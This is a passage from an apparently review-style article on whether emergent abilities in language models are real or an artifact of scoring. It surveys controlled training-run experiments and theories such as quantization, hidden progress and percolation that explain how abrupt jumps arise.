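Multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, each calculated given the correct tokens before it, gives exactly the probability of writing that answer, without assuming independence. The inaccuracy comes from using a single average p for every question and every position. Suppose p is 1 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half. The average is 0.9, so the formula predicts a score of 35% on ten-token answers, but the real score would be about 55%. Variation between questions can therefore make the distortion smaller than the formula implies.

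In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, including addition, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A constant, independent error rate per token fitted the results badly. A formula with two adjustable numbers, one for the noise per token and one for how many wrong tokens are plausible, fitted better. They propose that small errors accumulate in the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and that the model gives a wrong answer when these errors cross a threshold. Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and drops on longer ones.

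Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt forced the model to follow a single procedure, so Pro may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The experiments cast doubt on the exact shape of Schaeffer's curves, but they vary the length of the task rather than the size of the model, so they don't show that any jump with scale was real.

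*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error and that the rest are nearly certain once the context is clear. If so, the exponent k should be the number of difficult decisions in an answer, which may grow much more slowly than the answer's length.

Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a number for each word in a list and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers then edited the record of the model's earlier answers to include a chosen proportion of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected. Later mistakes don't change an exact-match score, because the first one already makes the answer wrong, but they do add to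 a count of wrong tokens. The lenient measure may therefore fit its simple formula worse than exact match does.

Hu and colleagues found a more serious difficulty. If the formula and the power law both hold, plotting ln(−ln(score)) against ln N gives a straight line. They prove that if a task's steps improve at different rates, progress on this plot slows down, because the hardest step limits the whole task. But on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from the prompt, progress sped up, which can't result from multiplying steps that each follow a power law. The evidence is limited, with only 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters, but it suggests that at least some steep rises have another cause.

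### When only the whole answer is useful

Even if the scoring rule causes a jump, the jump may still matter to anyone who needs a fully correct answer. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Miranda replies that schools do give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, and don't conclude that the pupil can't do mathematics.

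Both scores are reasonable because they measure different things. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is learning to add should look at partly correct answers. A shop that uses the model to calculate bills should look at exact match, since one wrong digit makes the bill wrong. If exact match rises from 11% to 90%, the model has gone from useless to nearly usable for the shop, even if p rose smoothly.

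The same arithmetic means that a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. If a model succeeds at each step with constant probability p and cannot correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), as Sinha and colleagues show. At p = 0.99, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, it has an even chance of completing about 690, although the gain on a test of single steps would be less than one percentage point. In their running-total experiment, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

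The computer scientist Boaz Barak develops this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay published in December 2023 on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. This agrees with Schaeffer's group, whose paper Barak praises. But he doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require every step in a series to succeed. One mistake early in a chain of thought can make everything after it wrong.

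In such cases the multiplication is part of the task, whatever scoring rule a researcher chooses. If a program depends on 20 separate decisions, a model that gets each right 90% of the time will write a working program 12% of the time. At 99%, it will succeed 82% of the time. A researcher could give credit for each correct decision, but Barak points out that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. So researchers may forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

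### What the authors claimed

The paper is more cautious than its title. Its limitations section says the paper does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages. Some abilities might really appear abruptly, while others seem to only because of how they are scored. The paper adds that the best scoring rule may depend on human preferences, which might themselves have thresholds.

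Schaeffer went further than the paper in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper's experiments don't support that, because every smooth curve in them came from models that already existed. It is much easier to find a measure that improves smoothly after the fact than to choose one beforehand and use it to predict a larger model's performance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense, since the paper doesn't explain how to tell which measures will improve abruptly, or when. Wei would consider a smooth measure very significant if it could forecast exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

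Forecasting is difficult because the formula turns a small error in p into a large error in the score on long answers. If researchers predict p = 0.98 for a future model and the true value is 0.99, they will predict a score of 13% on 100-token answers, and the model will get 37%. The three Stanford researchers and others examined another difficulty, with multiple-choice tests, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Switching to the Brier score did not make results predictable, since it, like accuracy, depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option.

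## Controlled training runs

The developers of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM were trying to build good models, and they usually trained each size once. Size, training text and method often changed together from one family to the next. Researchers who train their own models can change one of these at a time, or repeat a run with only the random seed changed. Repeating runs is expensive, so most of them work with much smaller models.

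### Equal loss, equal scores

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer. They tested three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at regular intervals as they trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These needed separate runs because the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, follows a schedule fitted to the planned length of the run, so a model halfway through a long run isn't equivalent to one that has finished a run half as long.

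The team gave the models 12 tests and plotted the scores against pre-training loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on a lot of text scored about as well as a larger one trained on less if their losses matched. When the team plotted the scores against training compute instead, the curves for different sizes separated on most tests. Whether extra parameters or extra text had lowered the loss made little difference to the scores, and the GPT-3 graphs couldn't have shown this.

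Scores on eight of the tests rose from the start. The other four tests were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them. All three large models stayed at the level of guessing on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, and the 28 smaller ones never got much beyond guessing. Luck can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, since the test has 14,042 questions and a guesser's score would rarely stray from 25% by as much as one percentage point. The format doesn't explain it either, because scores rose from the start on RACE, a reading test that also has multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to difficulty, because RACE supplies an article to answer from and MMLU doesn't.

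Past 2.2, the scores climb gradually. This counts as emergence in Wei's sense, because the ability is absent and then present, and nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve. But a gradual climb is quite different from the popular picture of a model that suddenly masters a subject.

A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text and a floor below which the loss can't fall, the scaling law becomes

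loss = floor + (N/c)^α

where α is negative. The loss drops below a threshold η when

N > c × (η − floor)^(1/α)

Du and colleagues explain the size thresholds in the early graphs this way. It also explains why those thresholds moved around so much, since training on more text, or using it better, lowers the loss at every model size, so a smaller model can reach the loss an ability requires. Small differences in η greatly change the model size needed. If α were −0.5, an ability whose threshold was half as far above the floor would need four times as many parameters.

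The finding that equal loss gives equal scores has fairly broad support. It held for Pythia, a family of open models, and for most of the points the team read off the published graphs of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The threshold has less support. Pythia's largest model never did better than guessing on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta hadn't released the intermediate LLaMA models, so the evidence for the bend at 2.2 comes from three training runs. The 2.2 figure applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Xia's group had found a similar figure, 2.1, for some BIG-Bench tasks, but losses on different text aren't comparable, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

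Changing the training text can break the link between loss and ability. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities. They also describe *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them, and a similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss, so a harsh scoring rule didn't create them.

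### A better Brier score from a model that is still guessing

Du and colleagues checked whether the bend was a metric effect by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose, as accuracy had. But the Brier score, which Schaeffer's group had used to make jumps disappear, improved both before and after the threshold.

The early improvement doesn't show that the models were learning to answer the questions. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread, A is right a quarter of the time, for a Brier score of 0. Otherwise the score is 2, so the average is 1.5. Now suppose the model becomes less confident, still without reading the question:

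| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.02 | 25% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% (choosing at random) |

The score halves even though the model has learned only to be uncertain about its answers. Only a score below 0.75 requires the model to have learned some relation between questions and answers, and the models in the experiment reached such scores only after their loss had passed the threshold.

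Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer's group had rescored. If Schaeffer's group divided each Brier score by the number of options, as the published values suggest, then only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would mostly show smaller models improving from worse than guessing toward the guessing level. This depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's group calculated its scores, but it is a serious objection to treating those curves as evidence of gradual learning. Du's team didn't rescore the two sets of word problems for which it had used exact match, so some of the flat stretch there could still be a metric effect.

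### Two hundred runs of the same model

Zhao and colleagues instead trained very small models with hundreds of random seeds. In their main experiment, models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, so that they could handle carries in order. The researchers varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads (the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens) in each layer. They trained 200 models of each size, identical apart from the seed.

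At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some runs handled the longer numbers well and others hardly at all, with few in between. An invented example shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose that a failed run always scores 2%, and that both the chance of success and the score of a successful run rise steadily with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Average over all runs | Most common result |
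|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 40% | 10% | Failure |
| Second | 40% | 55% | 23% | Failure |
| Third | 60% | 70% | 43% | Success |
| Largest | 80% | 85% | 68% | Success |

Teams that train one model per size can get very different graphs by chance, even when the odds of success are the same for every team and change gradually with size. A team has about a 23% chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, and its graph would show a sharp jump, with scores of 2%, 2%, 70% and 85%. Another team might see four successes and a straight line from 40% to 85%. A third might see a success at the second size and a failure at the third, so the larger model would score worse.

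The real experiments showed a similar pattern. The most common score jumped at one size, while the share of runs scoring above 20%, and the average score of those runs, mostly rose gradually. A second task was to count from one number to another over longer stretches than the models had trained on. The researchers used 250 seeds per size. With the same data and settings, seed 93 produced a sharp jump and seed 205 produced a nearly straight line.

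On the counting task, with the number of layers fixed, the average score fell and then recovered as models got wider. Widening the models at first made them less likely to succeed, but among the runs that scored at least 50%, the average rose throughout.

Exact match could have caused the clusters, since on 40-digit answers it can make two rather similar models look like a failure and a success. To rule this out, the researchers took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure has no cutoff, and the addition runs still fell into two clusters. (They used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over all the tokens would hide them.)

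Schaeffer's group expected jumps to disappear under continuous measures, but these clusters remain under one. On the other side of the earlier argument, people who take a jump on a scaling curve to mark the model size at which an ability becomes possible are also wrong, at least for these tasks.

### The smallest model that can, and the size at which most do

Some models really were too small. Highly successful addition runs first appeared at three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, at two heads per layer. In the counting task, single-layer models were almost perfect within their training lengths, but none could count beyond them, however wide it was. The change was abrupt at this size, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task.

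Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes. In the invented example, even the smallest model has enough capacity to learn the skill, but a typical graph would place the threshold at the third size. A researcher with one run per size is likely to find the size at which most runs succeed and mistake it for the minimum size needed to learn the skill. If a model has a 5% chance of acquiring a skill in each run, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and nobody trains a very large model that many times.

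PaLM's score on Word in Context at 540 billion parameters shows that a model of that size can do the task. Its failure at 62 billion parameters is much weaker evidence that a model of that size can't, because it comes from a single run.

### Retraining the top of a real language model

People rarely use language models to add 40-digit numbers, so Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments on MMLU. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. Then they trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times per setting, although an appendix gives the number as 20 for the different mixtures used with the larger model.

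When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%, so adding parameters had much the same effect as adding practice data.

Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so the models that scored near 0% were mostly failing to give a valid answer. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a model had relearned the multiple-choice format, and only the runs that scored above 25% showed any knowledge of the subjects. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. It may still be relevant to the early MMLU graphs, because learning the format is one suggested cause of jumps on that test.

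The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The general training loss, however, had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so chance greatly affected a particular skill but had little effect on the general loss. This seems to conflict with the finding that models with equal loss get equal scores, but both results may hold under different conditions. Du's team trained each combination of model size and text once and followed broad trends, whereas Zhao's team looked for settings close to a threshold, where chance should matter most.

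In another experiment, bigger models applied a rule more consistently, but it wasn't always the correct one. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules. The correct one moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the simpler one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only for sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the researchers kept for the test. Models with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

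### Sudden learning within a single run

An ability can also appear suddenly while one model trains. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for this in Pythia models with between 14 and 410 million parameters, using copies saved during training from ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million solved it, while some of the smaller ones never did. The point in training at which models first succeeded varied considerably between seeds, but larger models succeeded earlier on average.

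This may explain Zhao's two clusters. If each run acquires a skill at a random moment and training stops at a fixed step, some runs will finish with the skill and others without it. Larger models learn sooner, so more of them acquire the skill before training stops. If this explanation is right, some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training. That may not apply to the addition models, which had already stopped improving on the lengths they trained on.

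In Pythia, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, so scoring didn't cause the jumps. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that each head gives to earlier tokens. In the model from just before the jump, they replaced only the attention weights of up to 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model could already do much of the task but wasn't attending to the right tokens.

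"Sudden" here means within 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run, because copies were saved 1,000 steps apart. A closer look can show gradual progress. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a network with one layer and one attention head to copy the first number in a list, then add each pair of neighbouring numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 17. Given 3, 9 and 12, it should write 3, 12 and 4. The loss stopped falling for a while, during which the model copied the first number correctly but otherwise tended to repeat itself. It then learned the rest very quickly, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers had been rising the whole time the loss was stuck.

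Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention weights directly. Multiplying the weights on the relevant numbers by ten from the start made the model learn sooner, and reducing them to a fifth or a half delayed it. Giving the network trained versions of its other main parts didn't remove the plateau. So in this task at least, the delay comes from learning which numbers to attend to.

Longer inputs make it harder for a model to learn which parts of the input matter. Baherwani and colleagues trained models on rows of coloured cells, in which each new cell depends on a cell in the previous row and its two neighbours. The models learned the task with rows of up to 256 cells, though more abruptly as the rows got longer. With 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps, even though the task worked in the same way. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, learning started almost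 at once. A graph of these results would show an ability disappearing between 256 and 512 cells, for reasons that have little to do with the rule's complexity.

Some transitions are more predictable than the ones in Pythia. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training across three seeds, and a formula based on the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and the length of each text predicted that point. Three seeds are few, but the contrast with Pythia may mean that a general-purpose mechanism forms at a fairly consistent point in training, while success on a particular prompt depends on several components having formed.

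A seemingly single ability can have parts that a model learns at different times. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) interrupted several number sequences, each with its own label, and later resumed one of them. A 2.4-million-parameter model learned to continue the resumed sequence after seeing its first new entry much earlier than it learned to produce that first entry from the label. The team found a similar gap in a translation task with OLMo, an open language model. A test that requires the whole answer would show no progress until the model had learned the slower part.

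Such events may be common. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated the loss into groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the smooth overall curve had hidden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers weaker support. It reports an abrupt shift in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare, but it studied only that model and measured properties such as word length and vocabulary, which are weak evidence of the model's ability to do a task.

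### Taking away the examples and the instructions

Researchers can also hold the model fixed and vary the help it gets. Most of the early evidence came from prompts with solved examples, so the apparent ability might be skill at using examples. In 2023 Lu and colleagues tested this on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Berti and colleagues report that, in these tests, models given no examples did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, questions about Hinduism, relies on memory, and the other tests the grammar of sentences with nonsense words. Lu's team concluded that the supposed reasoning abilities depend on learning from the prompt, and that instruction tuning (training on instructions paired with good responses) improves performance without adding real reasoning.

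The result is useful, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Solved examples also specify the task, and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may fail without them because it can't identify the task. Larger models are also better at learning from examples. If that accounts for many of the reported abilities, there may still be one emergent ability, rather than the dozens Wei's team counted.

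In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych followed this up by instruction-tuning 90 models, mainly versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They compared each tuned model, prompted without examples, with its untuned original, prompted with examples. The two tended to do well on the same tasks. They infer that tuning makes it easier to use what a model learned in pre-training, and that pre-training sets the limit on what the model can do. They accept that a model can extrapolate from its training data and not only recite it.

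This kind of correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some tasks are easier than others, and two models with quite different limits could still do best on the same ones. The tuning also used existing collections of language tasks and didn't include reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which developers now rely on for mathematics and code. Berti and colleagues object, correctly, that later models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have far surpassed those in Lu's tests. But those models had extensive post-training, so we can't infer from their scores what their pre-trained versions could do unaided.

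### From small models to the largest

The experiments differ widely in scale. Training Du's 32-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, somewhat more than GPT-3, so its results apply fairly directly to models of that generation. Zhao's largest addition models had around 40 million parameters, judging by their dimensions, which is less than 1/4,000 as many as GPT-3. The Pythia models in Baherwani's experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the team leaves open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

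If the same training can produce a jump with one seed and a straight line with another, then a jump on a single-seed graph doesn't establish a fixed threshold, whatever the size of the models. Results from small models are enough to show this, but they don't show that chance produced any particular jump in GPT-3 or PaLM. Larger models might vary less between seeds, as the bigger Qwen model did, or they might vary just as much on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

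The Qwen experiment is also limited because all 80 copies kept most of the same pre-trained parameters. It shows how much chance affects a damaged model when it relearns a skill. Models trained from scratch could vary more, because they would share no pre-trained parameters, or less, because they would have far more text to learn from.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang examined public test results for thousands of open models and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 tests. Zhao's results would lead us to expect a smooth average, but one would also appear if each model family had a sharp threshold at a different size because its developers used different data and methods. Telling these explanations apart at full scale would take repeated training runs near a suspected threshold, with only the seed changed. Google published only one run of the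 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and even five would have given more evidence about Word in Context.

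## Theories of how smooth learning can produce jumps

Controlled training runs show that a single ability can appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly, even when the ability is scored on a continuous scale. Several theories explain how both can happen at once, and more than one may apply to the same model. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues that each theory of deep learning identifies a real mechanism but depends on its own assumptions. Most of the theories below hold in small artificial problems, but it is hard to find out whether they hold for natural language.

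### A smooth curve made of many steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numerical sequence. They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most often needed quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If text calls for the kth quantum with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it is needed, then after the first n quanta

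loss − floor ∝ n^−α

Suppose that each token requires exactly one skill, and that skill k is required 1/k² as often as the first skill, so that α = 1. Suppose also that a model's loss on a token is higher by 2 if the model lacks the required skill.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Average added loss | Added loss on tokens that need skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.116 | 2 |
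| 20 | 3.0% | 0.059 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.030 | 2 |
| 80 | 0.76% | 0.015 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.38% | 0.008 | 0 |

Each doubling of the number of skills learned halves the average loss, as a power law with this exponent requires. The model learns skill 50 all at once, but only about one token in 4,100 needs it, so the average loss barely changes. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss follows the same curve as model size grows.

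Michaud's team built a test case in which the assumptions hold. It has 500 subtasks, each with its own secret set of three positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros. The network must classify the number of ones at those positions as odd or even, a problem known as sparse parity. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, while individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of network sizes.

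The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This fits the theory only if most tokens draw on several quanta. Pythia also had only one run per size, so Michaud's team accept that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They then tried to measure how often a model uses each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty that the team put at 0.2 or more. The theory predicts −1.08, so the result is compatible with it, but the test is very loose. An exponent of −1.24 would mean that making a model ten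 times larger lowers its loss by 42%, while the scaling that the team measured in Pythia gives 17%.

The theory makes predictions that the others don't. A model should gain an ability once it is large enough to reach that ability's place in the frequency order, so one could forecast when this will happen by estimating how often the ability is needed to predict the training text. Scores on a test should jump if its questions depend on one quantum, or on several with similar frequencies, and rise gradually if they depend on quanta with a wide range of frequencies.

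The theory also predicts that if loss falls with model size as N^(−α), it falls with training text as D^(−α/(α+1)). The published fit for Chinchilla has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.25 for tokens, below the fitted value of 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, allows the two exponents to be equal, but the paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

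Michaud's team consider discreteness their riskiest assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from the structure of the data, but in its model, networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. If that is right, the average can be smooth even if no single ability jumps.

### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

Even learning a single quantum may be less sudden than it looks. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parity alone, for example with three relevant positions out of 50. Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose sharply to 100%. A network that uses two right positions and one wrong one is still correct only half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show how close it is to the solution.

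The network seems to make progress throughout the flat stretch, even though its performance looks like that of a random search through the 19,600 possible sets of three. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak's team saw no successes near the start in a million training runs on a small version of the problem. The time a network took depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. The largest change in any weight also grew steadily during the flat stretch.

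Their explanation is that training pushes the weights on the relevant positions slightly harder than the others, and the difference grows faster as it gets larger. They prove this for a simplified network that multiplies several sums together, each containing one relevant position. With three sums, each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, or w² if all three are equal. Starting from 1, w needs 0.9 units of time to reach 10 and only 0.09 more to reach 100. The network's accuracy stays close to chance until w outweighs all the irrelevant weights in its sum, which happens only near the end of training.

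The loss is flat too, so a gentler scoring rule wouldn't reveal the progress. Unlike the other theories, this one predicts that measurements inside the network could show an ability developing before any test of the network's outputs does. Barak's team left open whether tasks in natural language contain searches of this kind. In a small transformer that Gopalani and Hu trained, attention also shifted to the right numbers while the loss stayed flat, but that task was artificial too.

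The experiments with hundreds of seeds fit the idea that starting weights matter. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík argues that abilities arise from complex nonlinear dynamics, not from parameter counts alone. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the outcome as much as replacing all the weights at random. His explanation may be true, but it is too general to predict which ability will appear or when.

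### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat overall score can also hide opposing trends on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, analysed 56 language models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks. They sorted the questions by difficulty and scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct option. As scale increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until scores on the easy questions began to rise for the second time.

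One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question, which makes them worse until they learn to handle the negation. They suggest that the dip on easy questions comes from overfitting, which larger models avoid.

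This theory has two points in its favour. It started from natural language models, and it alone predicts that some questions get worse just before the jump. But the sorting method may have produced part of the pattern, because Wu and Lo defined a question as easy if the smaller models did well on it. If models develop a habit as they grow, such as favouring the first option, the questions on which it helps will land in the easy group and improve, while the others will land in the hard group and get worse, even if the models have learned nothing about the subject. One of the easiest questions was how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models' average probabilities for options A to D were 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, which looks more like a preference for early options or large numbers than knowledge of 1935. Such a habit could explain why the groups diverge, but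 not why both later improve.

### Tasks that wait for their last component

Many tasks need several skills at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with image generators. The researchers trained them on images of circles and triangles that were large or small and red or blue, leaving out some combinations, including small blue triangles. Asked for a small blue triangle, the generator got the shape and size right fairly early in training but kept producing red, the more common colour. When it learned to change the colour, at around the 40th pass through the data, small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly.

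Suppose that a model has probability p of acquiring each skill in any one step of training, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model has a 10% chance of learning each missing skill at every step, independently of the others, its chance of having one particular skill is 65% after 10 steps, 88% after 20 and 96% after 30. Its chance of having all ten skills that a task needs is 1%, 27% and 65% at the same points.

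The arithmetic is like the p^k argument about exact match, except that it multiplies skills instead of tokens, so it can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. Okawa's team got their result by multiplying three separate scores. An average of the three would have risen more smoothly, but they consider the average misleading.

The formula also predicts that a model will learn complicated tasks soon after simpler ones. With p = 0.1, a model has at least an even chance of having learned one skill after 7 steps, all of ten skills after 26 and all of a hundred after 48. Once it has learned nearly all the component skills, it should become able to combine them in many ways at about the same time. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order of learning with photographs of faces, but they tested image generators, not language models. They compare studying these generators to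 studying laboratory mice, which can suggest hypotheses about people but not settle them.

### When scattered facts join up

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) moved from images to text, training a small GPT-style model on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties. Only some properties suit each entity, so a man can walk, for example, but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects. Shortly afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences from given words, whether or not the scoring gave partial credit.

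The model took longer to learn which descriptions suit which entities, and the team use percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered links join into a network, to explain this. Suppose the training text says that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. "Lawyer" is then linked to "stoic" through "walks" and "man", so the model could infer that lawyers can be stoic without having read it. With few links, most words belong to small, separate clusters. Beyond a critical number of links, most of the clusters merge into one, and a large share of the valid pairs of entities and descriptions become possible to infer at about the same time.

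For E entities and K properties, the critical number of links is roughly √(E × K). With 100 entities and 400 properties, that is 200 of the 40,000 possible links. With four times as many properties, it is 400, so the transition should come after twice as much training. The transition in the model's choice of descriptions followed this rule. The transition for unscrambling instead moved in proportion to K^1.5, which means eight times as much training for four times as many properties. The team have no explanation for this, and the exponent changed again when they doubled the number of entities.

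In the quantization model, skills are independent, and when a model learns each one depends on that skill's frequency. Percolation theory instead predicts that several tasks improve together, soon after the model acquires a structure they share. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies a similar idea to skills, where advanced skills build on basic ones. In this theory, a model succeeds at a task once paths connect all the skills the task needs, and this transition occurs as model size increases.

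Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for shared structures in saved copies of Pythia, but leave that for later work. Berti and colleagues note that researchers haven't checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for any internal mechanism.

### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume the scaling law holds and ask what it implies about skills. Only the loss above the scaling law's floor, the avoidable loss, reflects misunderstanding. Under the Chinchilla formula, increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves the avoidable loss, even if the total loss hardly changes.

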